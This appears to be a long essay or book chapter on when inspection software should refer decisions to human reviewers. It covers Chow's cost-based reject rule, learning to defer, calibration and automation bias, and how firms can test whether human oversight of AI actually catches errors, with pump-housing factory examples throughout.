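C. K. Chow, who studied machines that recognise characters, worked out such a rule. *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) traces the idea to his 1957 work, though people usually cite his 1970 paper. Chow called it a "reject option" because the machine declines to classify the case. In a factory, "refer" is clearer, because inspectors also reject bad parts.

Under Chow's rule, the machine refers a case when a review costs less than the expected cost of the machine's best choice. The expected cost of a choice is the cost of each possible mistake multiplied by its probability. In the simplest version, all mistakes cost the same. Count that cost as 1, and let λ be the cost of a review on the same scale. If the most probable answer has probability P, the machine's best choice is wrong with probability 1 − P, so it should refer when

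λ < 1 − P, which is the same as P < 1 − λ.

If a mistake costs 50 euros and a review costs 1 euro, λ is 0.02, and the machine should refer every case in which it is less than 98 per cent sure. When mistakes have different costs, as they usually do in a factory, the machine has to work out the expected cost of each option and compare the lowest with the cost of a review.

### Accept, scrap or refer

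Suppose that shipping a bad housing costs the plant 500 euros, scrapping a good one costs 20, and a review costs 2. Correct decisions cost nothing extra. If the camera's software gives a housing a probability *p* of being defective, the expected costs in euros are:

- *Accept*: 500*p*
- *Scrap*: 20(1 − *p*)
- *Refer to a perfect reviewer*: 2

Without a reviewer, the gate should accept a housing when 500*p* is less than 20(1 − *p*), that is, when *p* is below 20/520, or about 0.038. *A Hybrid Statistical Learning Framework for Capability-Based Decision Support in Manufacturing* (2026) gives the general rule that the threshold is the cost of a false rejection divided by the sum of the two error costs. The gate would scrap a housing that was 95 per cent likely to be good, because accepting it would cost 25 euros on average and scrapping it 19.

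If the reviewer is perfect, referral is cheaper than accepting when 2 < 500*p*, which means *p* is above 0.004. It is cheaper than scrapping when 2 < 20(1 − *p*), which means *p* is below 0.9. The gate should then accept below 0.004, scrap above 0.9, and refer everything in between.

The estimated probability that a housing is good therefore has to reach 99.6 per cent before the gate ships it, but the probability that it is bad only has to reach 90 per cent before the gate scraps it. If the gate used a single threshold of 95 per cent for both decisions, it would ship a housing with a 4 per cent chance of a defect, at an expected cost of 20 euros, when a review would have cost 2. It would also refer a housing that was 92 per cent likely to be bad, although scrapping it would have been slightly cheaper.

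### A reviewer who makes mistakes

Now suppose that the inspector misses 20 per cent of defects and wrongly rejects 5 per cent of good parts. The first figure is realistic. *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (2024) reports an experiment at a Siemens factory in which workers who saw only a quality score from an AI missed 18 per cent of the defects.

The cost of a referral now includes her mistakes:

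2 + 0.2 × 500*p* + 0.05 × 20(1 − *p*) = 2 + 100*p* + 1 − *p* = 3 + 99*p*

Referral is cheaper than accepting when 3 + 99*p* < 500*p*, or 3 < 401*p*, so *p* must be above about 0.0075. Referral is cheaper than scrapping when 3 + 99*p* < 20 − 20*p*, or 119*p* < 17, so *p* must be below about 0.143. The table shows the expected costs in euros for five housings.

| Probability of a defect | Accept | Scrap | Perfect reviewer | Fallible reviewer | Best choice with the fallible reviewer |
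|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.50 | 19.98 | 2.00 | 3.10 | Accept |
| 0.005 | 2.50 | 19.90 | 2.00 | 3.50 | Accept |
| 0.05 | 25.00 | 19.00 | 2.00 | 7.95 | Refer |
| 0.5 | 250.00 | 10.00 | 2.00 | 52.50 | Scrap |
| 0.95 | 475.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 97.05 | Scrap |

The upper limit falls from 0.9 to 0.143. If a housing is probably bad, the inspector can save at most a casting worth 20 euros, but she may let through a defect that costs 500. When the chance of a defect is one in two, a referral costs more than five times as much as scrapping the part. The software's predictions are least certain for these housings, so it would be a mistake to refer the most uncertain cases to the inspector. The right thresholds depend on her error rates as much as on the software's.

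A reviewer who makes many errors can still be useful for some parts. Referral saves most when *p* is about 0.038, where accepting and scrapping both cost 19.23 euros. At that point a review costs 2 euros plus 19.23 times the sum of the reviewer's two error rates. The review is worthwhile only if that sum is below about 0.9, while tossing a coin would give a sum of 1. If each review cost 10 euros, the sum would have to be below about 0.48.

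A firm has to measure the inspector's error rates on the parts she reviews, which are harder than average. She may miss more than 20 per cent of their defects even if she misses only 20 per cent on the whole line. Her performance can also change during a shift. *Human in the AI loop via xAI and Active Learning* (Rožanec, Montini and colleagues, 2023) describes an EU research project with Philips and the Portuguese car-parts maker Iber-Oleff, in which people labelled images less accurately as time went on. The researchers attributed this to fatigue and suggested mixing in artificial images with known defects, which would let a firm measure how attentive its inspectors are.

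The inspector's workload depends on how many housings fall inside the referral band, which the band's width alone does not show. If the side tray fills faster than she can empty it, the plant can raise the 2-euro figure in the formula until the band is narrow enough for her to keep up.

### Learning to defer

The formula above uses one average error rate for all defects. Suppose two thirds of the defects are pores, of which the inspector misses 5 per cent, and one third are hairline cracks, of which she misses half. Her average miss rate is still 20 per cent. For a part with a 10 per cent chance of a pore, a referral costs about 5 euros and scrapping costs 18, so the gate should refer it. For a part with a 10 per cent chance of a crack, a referral costs about 28 euros and scrapping still costs 18, so the gate should scrap it. If it used only the average error rate, the gate would refer both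 parts.

*Learning to defer* trains a system to make such distinctions itself. The training records contain each part's photograph, its true condition and the inspector's answer. Besides "good" and "bad", the system can also output "give it to the inspector". During training, this third output incurs the cost of a review, plus the cost of a mistake if the inspector's answer was wrong. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) describes this way of assigning a cost to consulting an expert. It is the same idea as 3 + 99*p*, except that the system learns how the cost varies from part to part. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026) presents learning to defer as an extension of Chow's work and cites papers from 2018 and 2020 among the early examples.

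Training on the inspector's answers can also change what the software learns about the parts. Charusaie, Mozannar and colleagues (2022), in *Sample Efficient Learning of Predictors that Complement Humans*, argue that the system should aim to be accurate where the person is weak, rather than aim for the lowest average error. At the plant, the software would then be especially good at detecting cracks, even if it were a little worse at detecting pores.

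The plant would need many parts for which it knows both the inspector's answer and the correct one, and it would have to collect this data again for a new inspector. *No Need for Learning to Defer?* (2025) proposes a way of choosing between several experts without training on such data. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) and *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) address reviewers who tire or change over time.

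The training can also go wrong. *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (2026) reports that one older method's own accuracy on a standard set of everyday images fell from 83 to 68 per cent as the number of simulated experts grew from 8 to 32. Another method ended up deferring every case on forest-cover data. A plant with one or two inspectors may not have the first problem, but it should check that the software can still judge parts on its own.

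### Referral in industrial inspection

Learning to defer seems to have few, if any, published results in factory inspection. In most recent studies in this field, the software refers cases based on its own uncertainty and is not trained on a reviewer's answers.

The most detailed results come from semiconductor manufacturing. *Morphology-Aware Ambiguity Learning for Wafer Defect Decision Support* (Chu and Chung, 2026) describes software that classifies patterns in wafer maps, which show where the faulty chips lie on a disc of silicon. Engineers use the pattern, such as a ring or a scratch, to find out what went wrong in production. If the software is at least 95 per cent confident, it labels the pattern itself. If it is less confident and its two leading candidates have similar shapes, it offers both to an engineer. It sends all other wafers for a full review.

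On a test set of about 34,600 wafers, the software labelled 94.2 per cent alone. About 99.75 per cent of those labels were correct, and about 80 wrong ones would have gone through unseen. The software offered two candidate labels for 1.9 per cent of the wafers and sent 3.8 per cent for full review. Its first guess would have been wrong for about a quarter of the fully reviewed wafers, a far higher error rate than for those it labelled alone. But nearly 59 per cent of the fully reviewed wafers had no defect pattern, and engineers would have spent much of their review time on them.

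Chu and Chung also estimated costs, counting a full review as 1, a check of two candidates as 0.2 and a wrong automatic label as 10. Offering two candidates then cost 19 per cent less than sending every doubtful wafer for full review. They assumed these costs rather than taking them from a factory. No engineers took part, and the calculation includes no cost for their mistakes, so the saving is what a firm might expect if reviewers were perfect. With these costs, the simple form of Chow's rule would set the threshold for a full review at 90 per cent confidence, not 95.

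Butt, Romanelli and de Guzman (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty-Aware Defect Detection for Quality Control in Medical Device Manufacturing*, trained a model that could abstain on reports about medical devices. When it abstained on 10 per cent of 266,170 reports from an FDA database, its error rate on the rest fell by 48 per cent. At that rate, people would have to read about 26,600 reports, and the study does not cover how well they would do this.

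### Probabilities that are wrong

Chow assumed that the true probabilities are known, as *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) points out, but real software estimates them from data. The survey *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021) calls Chow's rule inappropriate when these estimates are inexact. The software must at least be well calibrated, meaning that its estimates match how often housings are bad.

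A model can be accurate but badly calibrated. *RobustDefect-LLM* (2026) describes an inspection system for steel surfaces that classified 268 of 270 test images correctly. The system refers every image on which its confidence is below 90 per cent to a person, which meant 237 of the 270. On 223 of these, its confidence averaged about 80 per cent, but every answer was right. Both mistakes were among the other 14, on which its confidence was below 60 per cent. A threshold of 60 per cent would still have referred both mistakes and sent the reviewer 223 fewer images, but two mistakes are too few to base a threshold on.

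Overconfident software can cost a plant more than underconfident software, which wastes the reviewer's time. Suppose the software gives some housings a 0.3 per cent chance of a defect when the true figure is 2 per cent. The gate accepts them, which costs the plant an average of 10 euros each. Referring them to the inspector would have cost about 5 euros each, even though the inspector misses some defects. If the software instead estimates 2 per cent when the true figure is 0.3 per cent, the gate refers housings that it should have accepted, and the plant loses less than 2 euros on each.

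Engineers can correct the estimates by comparing them with the true condition of a few thousand parts. This is difficult near the lower threshold, where the probabilities are tiny. If the true defect rate is 0.5 per cent, a sample of 1,000 housings could by chance contain anywhere from one to ten bad ones. The plant also has to test a random sample of the housings that the gate accepted, because the referred housings don't include the defective ones that the software passed with high confidence. *Active Learning and Novel Model Calibration Measurements for Automated Visual Inspection* (2022) proposes ways of estimating calibration without knowing the true answers, which could reduce this work. Rožanec and colleagues add that different models distribute their scores differently, so the plant may need a new threshold when it replaces the model.

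### Conditions that change

Good calibration lasts only while new cases resemble the ones engineers used to check it. *RobustDefect-LLM* reports that mild blur, noise and changes of brightness in the test images reduced the system's accuracy from 99 to 88 per cent, and that stronger distortion reduced it to 39 per cent. A dirty lens or a failing lamp could have a similar effect at the plant. Referral would limit the resulting errors only if the software's confidence fell along with its accuracy.

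That may not happen when a new kind of defect appears. Sapoutzoglou, Ribaira and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Visual Quality Inspection under Data Scarcity in Manufacturing*, warn that a model trained on few examples may confidently classify an unfamiliar defect as a familiar one. They are developing a system to inspect the printing on Philips shavers. A detector trained only on good shavers first looks for anything unusual, and a separate classifier then names the defect or refers the shaver to a person. They have not yet tested the whole system. They tested the classifier on 24 real images. On an easier test with 16 images, one version showed no uncertainty about its own knowledge. They think this probably reflects the small test and the way they measured uncertainty, rather than a model with nothing left to learn.

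Demand forecasts in early 2020 had the same weakness. The pandemic closed shops and factories within weeks, and many forecasts failed because they relied on sales from years when nothing similar had happened. A program trained on five ordinary years at the pump-housing plant would have predicted an ordinary April with a narrow margin of error. It would have ordered sand for the moulds as usual and referred nothing to the purchasing manager, although the staff all knew that conditions had changed. Tripathi, Muhr and colleagues (2020), in *Ensuring the Robustness and Reliability of Data-Driven Knowledge Discovery Models*, note that models in manufacturing usually assume that new data have the same statistical characteristics as the training data. They list outside effects and gradual change among the problems engineers must handle.

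A firm therefore needs some reasons for referral that do not depend on the software's confidence. After a known change, such as a new alloy, a new camera or a lockdown, it can refer every case until engineers have rechecked the calibration. It can also refer cases when the average brightness of the photographs or the daily number of rejects moves outside its usual range.

### Decisions to take out first

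The calculation for the housings works because the plant can state every cost in euros and can learn afterwards which parts were bad. Neither is possible for the dismissal. If the firm priced a wrongful dismissal at 20,000 euros and a hearing with the personnel manager at 200, Chow's rule would have the software dismiss a worker without a hearing whenever it estimated the chance of a mistake at below 1 per cent. Software that estimated this chance at 0.5 per cent for every worker would never refer a case. It could give the same estimate for the man who trained the newcomer, because it does not count training.

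Raising the price of a wrongful dismissal would not account for the employee's claim to a hearing, which, as Susienka understands it, does not depend on how likely a mistake is. To include that claim, the firm could add a fixed charge for every dismissal the software decides alone. Any charge above 200 euros would send all cases to the manager. That has the same effect as reserving the decision for her, except that someone who wanted to save her time could later lower the charge without anyone noticing.

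Under this rule, higher stakes do not necessarily mean that people decide more cases. If the housing is for a dialysis machine and the plant prices a missed defect at 500,000 euros, the gate should refer only housings with a probability of a defect between about 0.0000075 and 0.00017. It would scrap a housing with a one-in-a-thousand chance of a defect without anyone looking at it, because the risk that an inspector would miss the defect is now too great. That is sensible as long as castings are plentiful and scrapping one harms nobody.

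In a shortage, scrapping a sound housing may delay a patient's treatment. The plant would then have to decide how much weight to give harm from defects relative to harm from delays, and that is the moral decision. Even the method that Butt and colleagues used for medical devices has a single setting for how readily the model abstains, which treats false alarms and missed defects alike, although they point out that a false alarm costs money while a missed defect can seriously harm a patient.

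Legal duties do not depend on the software's confidence either. A Qualified Person must certify a batch of tablets even if the software estimates the chance of a fault at one in a million.

The firm should therefore sort decisions by type and take out the moral and reserved ones before it sets any threshold. In the software, it can attach the instruction "a person decides" to a type of decision, such as a dismissal or the division of scarce housings. The system then passes every case of that type to a person without comparing its confidence with a threshold.

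## Whether human review works

The best thresholds for referring pump housings to an inspector depend on how many defects she misses. But her error rate can change with what the software shows her. If it labels a housing "good", she may overlook a crack that she would have found on her own. Firms and lawmakers have people review machines' decisions to catch errors and to have someone who can fairly be held responsible for the result. Researchers have tested whether review achieves each of these aims.

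### Automation bias and complacency

Automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine without checking it enough, leads to two kinds of error. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a paper on hiring software, quotes the distinction from the psychologist Kathleen Mosier and her colleagues. In an *omission error*, a person fails to notice a problem because the machine did not report it, as when the inspector passes a cracked housing because the camera passed it. In a *commission error*, she follows the machine's wrong advice, as when she scraps a housing because the camera mistook a drop of oil for a pore.

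According to *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, most definitions of complacency agree that a complacent operator checks an automated system less often than she should and performs worse as a result. Researchers usually measure complacency by whether operators miss a failure or how long they take to notice it. Both measures are indirect, because even an attentive operator can miss a failure that her display barely shows.

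People become complacent more easily when a system is reliable. In one experiment described in the same paper, participants caught more failures when the automation failed more often, but still fewer than people who did the task by hand. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* adds that clinicians are least likely to catch errors when they have several tasks at once and are near the end of a shift. Telling people to concentrate doesn't solve the problem either. *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* cites several studies in which people could not sustain efficient attention for hours. Checking a machine that is nearly always right also brings very little reward.

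Researchers measure automation bias by deliberately giving people wrong advice. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) summarises an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists rated 40 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. Twelve of the suggestions were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists gave the correct rating 79.7 per cent of the time when the suggestion was right and 19.8 per cent when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists gave the correct rating 82.3 and 45.5 per cent of the time, respectively.

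Part of that fall may be the loss of useful help, so a comparison with people who had no advice is more informative. *Human-AI Collaborative Game Testing with Vision Language Models* (2025) includes this comparison for people looking for defects in video games. On cases that the AI misjudged, testers were less accurate with the AI (20.3 per cent right) than without it (32.2 per cent). In *Beyond Recommendations* (2024), pilots had to choose an airport in a scenario where the tempting choice, Hanover, was running out of capacity. Six of the eight pilots whose system recommended Hanover chose it without considering the traffic, compared with one of the eight who had no AI support. The groups were very small, but the difference was large.

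Many experiments probably exaggerate automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found it and four that did not. All four that did not find it tested experts on tasks from their own work, while five of the nine used online workers, who earn more by hurrying and had no stake in the answers. Factory inspectors are more like the experts, but so were the radiologists in Dratsch's study. When the suggestion was wrong, more than half of the very experienced radiologists' ratings were wrong too.

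An inspection cell at Silverline, a Turkish maker of kitchen hoods, could encourage omission errors. Ünal, Okasha and colleagues (2026) describe the cell, which their own firm helped to develop, in *AI-Driven Collaborative Assembly Line Inspection*. A robot arm moves a camera over each hood, and the software marks possible defects for an operator to check. The time per hood fell from 82 to 61 seconds, and the station now needs one operator instead of three. Operators looked at the product 82 per cent less often and found the work less mentally demanding.

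Ünal and colleagues count the reduction in visual inspection as a benefit, and it does reduce eye fatigue. But the operator now mainly checks what the software has marked. She can correct false alarms, which made up most of the software's errors, but has little chance of finding a defect the software missed. The paper doesn't report how many defects both of them missed, so the faster inspection could be better or worse than the old one.

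### People and machines together

Even a reviewer who sometimes follows bad advice could improve decisions overall. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, the AI alone, and the two together. They expressed differences in performance as Hedges' *g*, the gap between two averages divided by the spread of individual results, with a correction for small samples.

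People working with AI did better than people alone, with an effect size (*g*) of 0.64. But they did worse than either people or AI alone, whichever was better, by 0.23 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). The loss was 0.27 in tasks where people chose between fixed options. In tasks where they created something, such as a text or an image, they gained 0.19, though this could have been due to chance. The difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant. Reviewing a machine's output is usually a choice between fixed options, because the reviewer accepts or rejects it.

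Who was better at the task mattered even more. When people alone beat the AI, the combination beat both, by 0.46. When the AI alone beat people, adding a person reduced its performance by 0.54. In one study, the AI recognised fake hotel reviews with 73 per cent accuracy and people with 55 per cent, and together they reached 69 per cent. When the same researchers tested how well each identified bird species in photographs, the AI again scored 73 per cent, but people scored 81 and the combination 90. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the machine. If so, a reviewer would add least where the machine is better than she is, which is also where a firm is most likely to have automated the decision.

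Generative AI has not changed the pattern so far. For *AutoAnalysis*, a preprint dated October 2026, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) had AI agents search for newer experiments and extract the results. Across 420 papers, nearly all absent from the earlier analysis, people working with AI did better than people alone by 0.53. In the 171 results that also included the AI alone, the combination did worse by 0.35 than whichever was better, the people alone or the AI alone. The confidence intervals of the two analyses overlap, so this does not show that combinations have got worse. The researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage of the agents' work, so some of the numbers may be wrong.

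Both analyses measure average performance, whereas a firm may keep a reviewer to prevent one rare disaster that would hardly affect an average. They also compare the combination with the better of the person or the AI working alone, and a firm may not know in advance which that is. Still, *AutoAnalysis* found that combinations did better when people and the AI handled different parts of a task, although this is only a correlation. At the pump-housing plant, the camera could check for pores while the inspector tests for leaks, instead of both judging the same photograph.

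Reviewers also need to notice when a machine that worked well starts to fail. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) had 48 physicians, 18 of them final-year students, classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with the help of an AI. They told the physicians that the AI had been 96 per cent accurate in validation. Its actual accuracy was 90 per cent in the first ten cases, then fell to 60, 50 and finally zero per cent.

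The physicians' accuracy fell from 81 to 58 per cent. Some of them also judged each recording before seeing the AI's answer, and the accuracy of these first judgements stayed about the same throughout. Only an eighth of the physicians mentioned afterwards that the AI had got worse, and three eighths said so when asked directly. In the last three blocks the physicians were more accurate than the AI, so they did catch some of its mistakes, but they would have been more accurate still if they had ignored it.

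### A reliable machine under a less reliable person

Söffker and Shyshova (2025), in *Reliability or ethics*, ask whether it is right to subordinate a more reliable machine to a less reliable person. In the experiment they report, people had between five and ten seconds to recognise objects in road traffic. Alone, they were wrong about 22 per cent of the time. When the AI marked the objects first and people checked its marks, the result was wrong 20 per cent of the time. When people judged first and the AI then prompted them to reconsider, it was wrong 32 per cent of the time. (One table in the paper has the two combined arrangements the other way round, but the detailed counts support this order.)

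Söffker and Shyshova's error rates for the AI and for people measure different things. The figures for people are shares of wrong answers. The AI's figure of 11.3 per cent is 100 per cent minus its "mean average precision", a score for how well software finds and locates objects. Although this figure is lower than that of every arrangement that included a person, it doesn't show that the AI did better.

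When the AI answered first, people correctly changed its answer in 496 of 3,390 cases and accepted a wrong answer in another 295. The AI seems to have been wrong in all 791 of these cases, which would make its error rate in the experiment at least 23 per cent. If so, human review improved the result slightly, even though people also made 386 wrong changes.

The question is still worth asking because some machines are more reliable than the people who can overrule them. Söffker and Shyshova observe that the usual reasons for giving people the last word are moral and legal, and that people also influence a machine's decisions when they choose its criteria and training data. For a standardised decision, such as whether a housing has a pore, this is a good argument for letting the more reliable machine decide and having people set its limits. The argument does not apply to decisions such as the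 dismissal, where people disagree about the right answer.

### Three kinds of human-in-the-loop

Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, classify arrangements by how far a person's answers can change the result. They borrow an idea from the theory of computation, in which a program can pause, put a question to an outside source called an oracle, and continue with the answer. Here the oracle is a person. A question counts as a "real query" only if different answers can lead to different outputs, and the option to stop the program does not count. This gives three set-ups:

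- *Trivial monitoring*: there are no real queries. The program's output does not depend on the person, who can only let it through or stop it.
- *Endpoint action*: there is one real query, at the end, and the person's answer is the output. Mathematicians call this a many-one reduction.
- *Involved interaction*: there are several real queries, possibly with no fixed limit, and the program goes on computing after each answer. This is a Turing reduction.

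A route planner can work in any of these ways. It can show the driver one route to accept or reject, offer a list to choose from, or plan the journey with her, from the departure time to the stops. At the pump-housing plant, a shift leader who can only approve or reject the roster is doing trivial monitoring, although most guidance would say she is in the loop. The inspector performs an endpoint action when deciding what happens to a doubtful housing. Engineers are in an involved interaction when they work with the software to find out why the plant keeps casting bad housings.

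Each set-up tends to fail in its own way. A person who can only stop the program has little to do, so she may get tired, trust it too much or lack the courage to intervene. With an endpoint action, she decides once, with no later check, so a confusing screen or a missing fact can spoil the decision. Involved interaction gives her the most power and shows her more of how the result came about, but it can exhaust her, and her many small answers may change very little. Chiodo and colleagues recommend going beyond trivial monitoring where possible, and think the law should distinguish between the set-ups.

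Chiodo and colleagues' classes measure how much people influence the output, not how well they check it. A Qualified Person can only certify or refuse a batch of medicine, so she may formally be doing trivial monitoring. With the test results and enough time, she could still be a better safeguard than a hurried inspector with five options on a screen. Chiodo and colleagues themselves call the power to stop a machine crucial for safety. They also point out that 20 yes-or-no questions can be formally equivalent to one choice from a list of more than a million options, although a person could cope only with the questions.

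They also describe a trade-off they call unavoidable. People can easily establish what the person did after an endpoint action, but the machine's reasoning remains hidden. A long interaction lets people see more of that reasoning, but they then struggle to tell which of forty answers led to the bad result.

"Unavoidable" seems too strong, because if a firm logs every answer and the program is deterministic, engineers can rerun it with one answer changed and see whether the result differs. In any case, a clear record of who approved a decision does not make it fair to blame that person.

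### Who gets the blame

In March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car killed a woman crossing a road in Arizona. As Chiodo and colleagues recount from the official investigation, the system detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. Its programmers had not prepared it for people crossing outside a crosswalk, and it classified her at different moments as a vehicle, a bicycle and something else. It warned the safety driver 0.2 seconds before the impact, about the time a person needs to react. The driver had had nothing to do for 19 minutes and was looking down, allegedly at her phone.

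Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber, and only the driver took criminal blame, pleading guilty to endangerment in 2023. Chiodo and colleagues write that the law did not hold the company accountable at all, but this overlooks Uber's settlement with the victim's relatives.

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this position a *moral crumple zone*. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's comparison, the nearest operator takes the blame for a failure they could barely control, which protects the technology and the firm behind it. Unlike a responsibility gap, a moral crumple zone leaves somebody to answer for the harm, but other people made most of the decisions that led to it.

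The operator may still deserve some blame. Uber's driver was supposed to watch the road, and most people would blame her if she was watching a video. But Uber had given her a job that requires hours of attention to a car that rarely needs it, and its managers could have known how people perform in such jobs.

Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026), in *Don't blame me*, tested how responsible people feel in this position. They had 274 people watch over a simulated delivery drone through ten emergencies. In each emergency, participants had seven seconds to choose one of six actions or reject them all. A simulated AI blocked actions it classed as unsafe, leaving some participants with all six and others with four, two or one. In the last emergency, every action led to a crash.

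Participants with only one option felt less responsible than the others, and felt that they knew less and had contributed less to the crash. The groups with two, four and six options did not clearly differ. Those with one option decided faster and more accurately, which is unsurprising because the AI always left the right action available in the first nine emergencies. Participants could reject every option but did so in fewer than 2 per cent of decisions, probably because doing nothing would not have saved the drone.

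The people who gave these ratings weren't flying a real drone, and they could feel less responsible without being less responsible. Still, their judgement seems sound, because a person who can only press "confirm" contributes little that deserves praise or blame. Faas and colleagues warn that designers might add a useless second option so that the overseer appears to have a choice. In their experiment, accuracy improved only when people had no meaningful choice left, and the researchers ask whether the law should require human oversight in such cases at all.

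Ben Green, an American scholar who studies governments' use of algorithms, examined 41 policies that call for human oversight and criticised them in 2022. He argued that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight they call for, and that the policies legitimise flawed systems because an agency can point to the person overseeing the software instead of showing that the software works. He wants agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, and to produce evidence that their form of oversight works before they rely on it.

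Green wrote about governments, but a software supplier can use the same excuse. It can offer a poor ranking program to the plant's personnel department and advertise "human review" as a safety feature. The firm might then buy software that it would have rejected without that promise of review.

Green is somewhat too pessimistic about people's abilities. The physicians in the heart-sound experiment caught some of the failing AI's mistakes, all of which would have gone through without them. But his demand for evidence is reasonable even if reviewers catch half of the errors, because a firm needs to know what share they catch.

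### What a reviewer needs

In 2024, Sarah Sterz and her colleagues proposed four conditions for effective oversight, which Chiodo and colleagues cite. The overseer must understand the system, have the power to intervene, have the self-control to act on her own judgement, and want the oversight to achieve its purpose. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) adds that errors must be detectable. A plant manager can use these conditions to ask about the reviewer's authority, time, information and practice.

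*Authority* means that the inspector can change the decision without asking anyone and without being penalised for it. Small obstacles can still discourage her from using it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI's labels and were less likely to correct its errors when a correction took extra effort. A plant creates such an obstacle if it lets her accept the camera's suggestion with one key but makes her fill in a form to overrule it. It could instead ask for her reasons in a random sample of the suggestions she accepts and those she overrules.

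The *time* available for each review is easy to calculate. Suppose the gate refers 600 housings to one inspector during an eight-hour shift. She has 48 seconds for each housing, or about 43 if she takes 45 minutes of breaks. That may be enough to tell a pore from a drop of oil under a lamp, but it is too little for a personnel manager to review a dismissal. If a proper check of a housing takes three minutes, she can do 160 in a shift, and the plant needs four inspectors, a narrower referral band or a different safeguard.

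*Independent information* is harder to provide. Having physicians commit to an answer before they saw the AI's, a popular remedy for automation bias, did not help in the heart-sound experiment. When the AI was wrong every time, physicians who judged first were 52 per cent accurate in the end, compared with 65 per cent for those who saw the AI's answer first. Judging first also gave the worst results in the traffic experiment.

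Schlicker and colleagues cautiously suggest that the physicians came to doubt themselves rather than the AI. The physicians' confidence in their first judgements fell as the AI got worse, although those judgements were as accurate as before. When their judgement differed from the AI's output, they had only the same recording to check. An inspector who disagrees with the camera's result could pressure-test the housing, and the personnel manager could ask the shift leader who had trained the newcomer.

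Reviewers need practice because they lose skills they no longer use. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out in 1983 that automation takes away operators' everyday practice but still leaves them to take over when something unusual happens. *Toward fairness in artificial intelligence for medical image analysis* describes the same danger for doctors, whose skills may have weakened by the time they have to take over from a machine.

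Some measurements now support this concern. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues reported in 2025 on four Polish clinics that had introduced AI for colonoscopies. In examinations without AI, doctors found potentially cancerous growths in 28.4 per cent of patients before the introduction and 22.4 per cent afterwards. The patients or the doctors' workload may also have changed, so AI may not explain the whole drop. A plant could switch off the camera's suggestions for one housing in twenty, which would keep its inspectors in practice and show how well they inspect without help.

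### Testing the reviewers

The most direct test is to introduce errors on purpose. The factory can mix housings with known cracks into the side tray, have the software suggest "good", and count how many the inspector catches. It should mark the cracked housings in a way that only a later station can read, so that none reaches a customer. In Germany, the works council would have a say in such tests.

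A few planted defects give only a very rough estimate of an inspector's miss rate. If she misses 2 out of 20, her true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1 to 32 per cent. With 20 misses out of 200, the range narrows to between 6 and 15 per cent. But planting that many makes defects more common than usual, and people find common things more easily than rare ones. In a 2005 experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, people who searched images for tools missed 7 per cent of them when half of the images contained one, and 30 per cent when only one image in a hundred did. An inspector who meets a planted crack every hour may therefore do much better than she would in an ordinary week.

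Planted errors also cover only the failures somebody thought of. Saw cuts that imitate cracks may be easier to see than real cracks, and a test of single mistakes does not show whether anyone would notice a camera that gets slightly worse every day. To test for that, the plant could copy the heart-sound experiment and make the suggestions gradually worse over a morning, using housings it will not ship.

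Override rates are easier to collect, because the software already records how often the reviewer changes its suggestion. But the rate alone can be badly misleading. Suppose the software makes one suggestion for each of the 600 referred housings, and 60 of those suggestions are wrong.

| Reviewer | Overrides | Errors corrected | Errors added | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 0 | 0 | 60 |
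| Someone who finds every error | 60 | 60 | 0 | 0 |
| Someone who overrides one in ten at random | 60 | 6 | 54 | 108 |

The last two reviewers both override 10 per cent of decisions, but one removes every error and the other nearly doubles the number of errors. A very low override rate is just as hard to interpret, because the software may be excellent or the inspector may have stopped looking.

*Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (2026), a paper on decision support in industrial tasks, lists three stricter definitions of relying too much on a machine. The first is accepting suggestions more often than the system is right. The second is accepting wrong suggestions more often than right ones. The third and strictest is accepting wrong suggestions in cases the person would have got right alone more often than accepting right suggestions in cases she would have got wrong. The random reviewer in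 the table meets none of these definitions, because she accepts nine in ten suggestions whether they are right or wrong, but she is useless as a check on the machine. The plant therefore has to know the true condition of a sample of housings, and count right and wrong overrides separately.

Records of what reviewers do on their screens have a similar weakness. In *Managing the unexpected*, Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2025) studied 92 people, mostly chemical engineering students, who ran a simulated formaldehyde plant. The study used data that a real control room could also log, such as the number of alarms an operator acknowledges and displays they open. Acknowledging many alarms can be a sign that an operator has not recognised the critical one. But in the hardest scenario, the group whose system filtered out unimportant alarms acknowledged more alarms than the group without the filter,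 and made fewer errors.

Reviewers cannot reliably judge how well they are doing. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people oversaw AI agents that wrote code. These reviewers ran tests and inspected the results, but never produced the one piece of evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. How often they found defects varied greatly from task to task, while their confidence stayed much the same.

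If the tests show that an inspector misses 40 per cent of the planted cracks, the plant should first check whether she had enough time and a way to test her suspicions. If she had both, another reminder to be careful is unlikely to help. The plant could lower the probability threshold above which the gate scraps a housing without her review, or add a pressure test. There may be no similar substitute for managers' review of the software that ranks staff, so a firm whose managers approve whatever it recommends may have to stop using it for dismissals.
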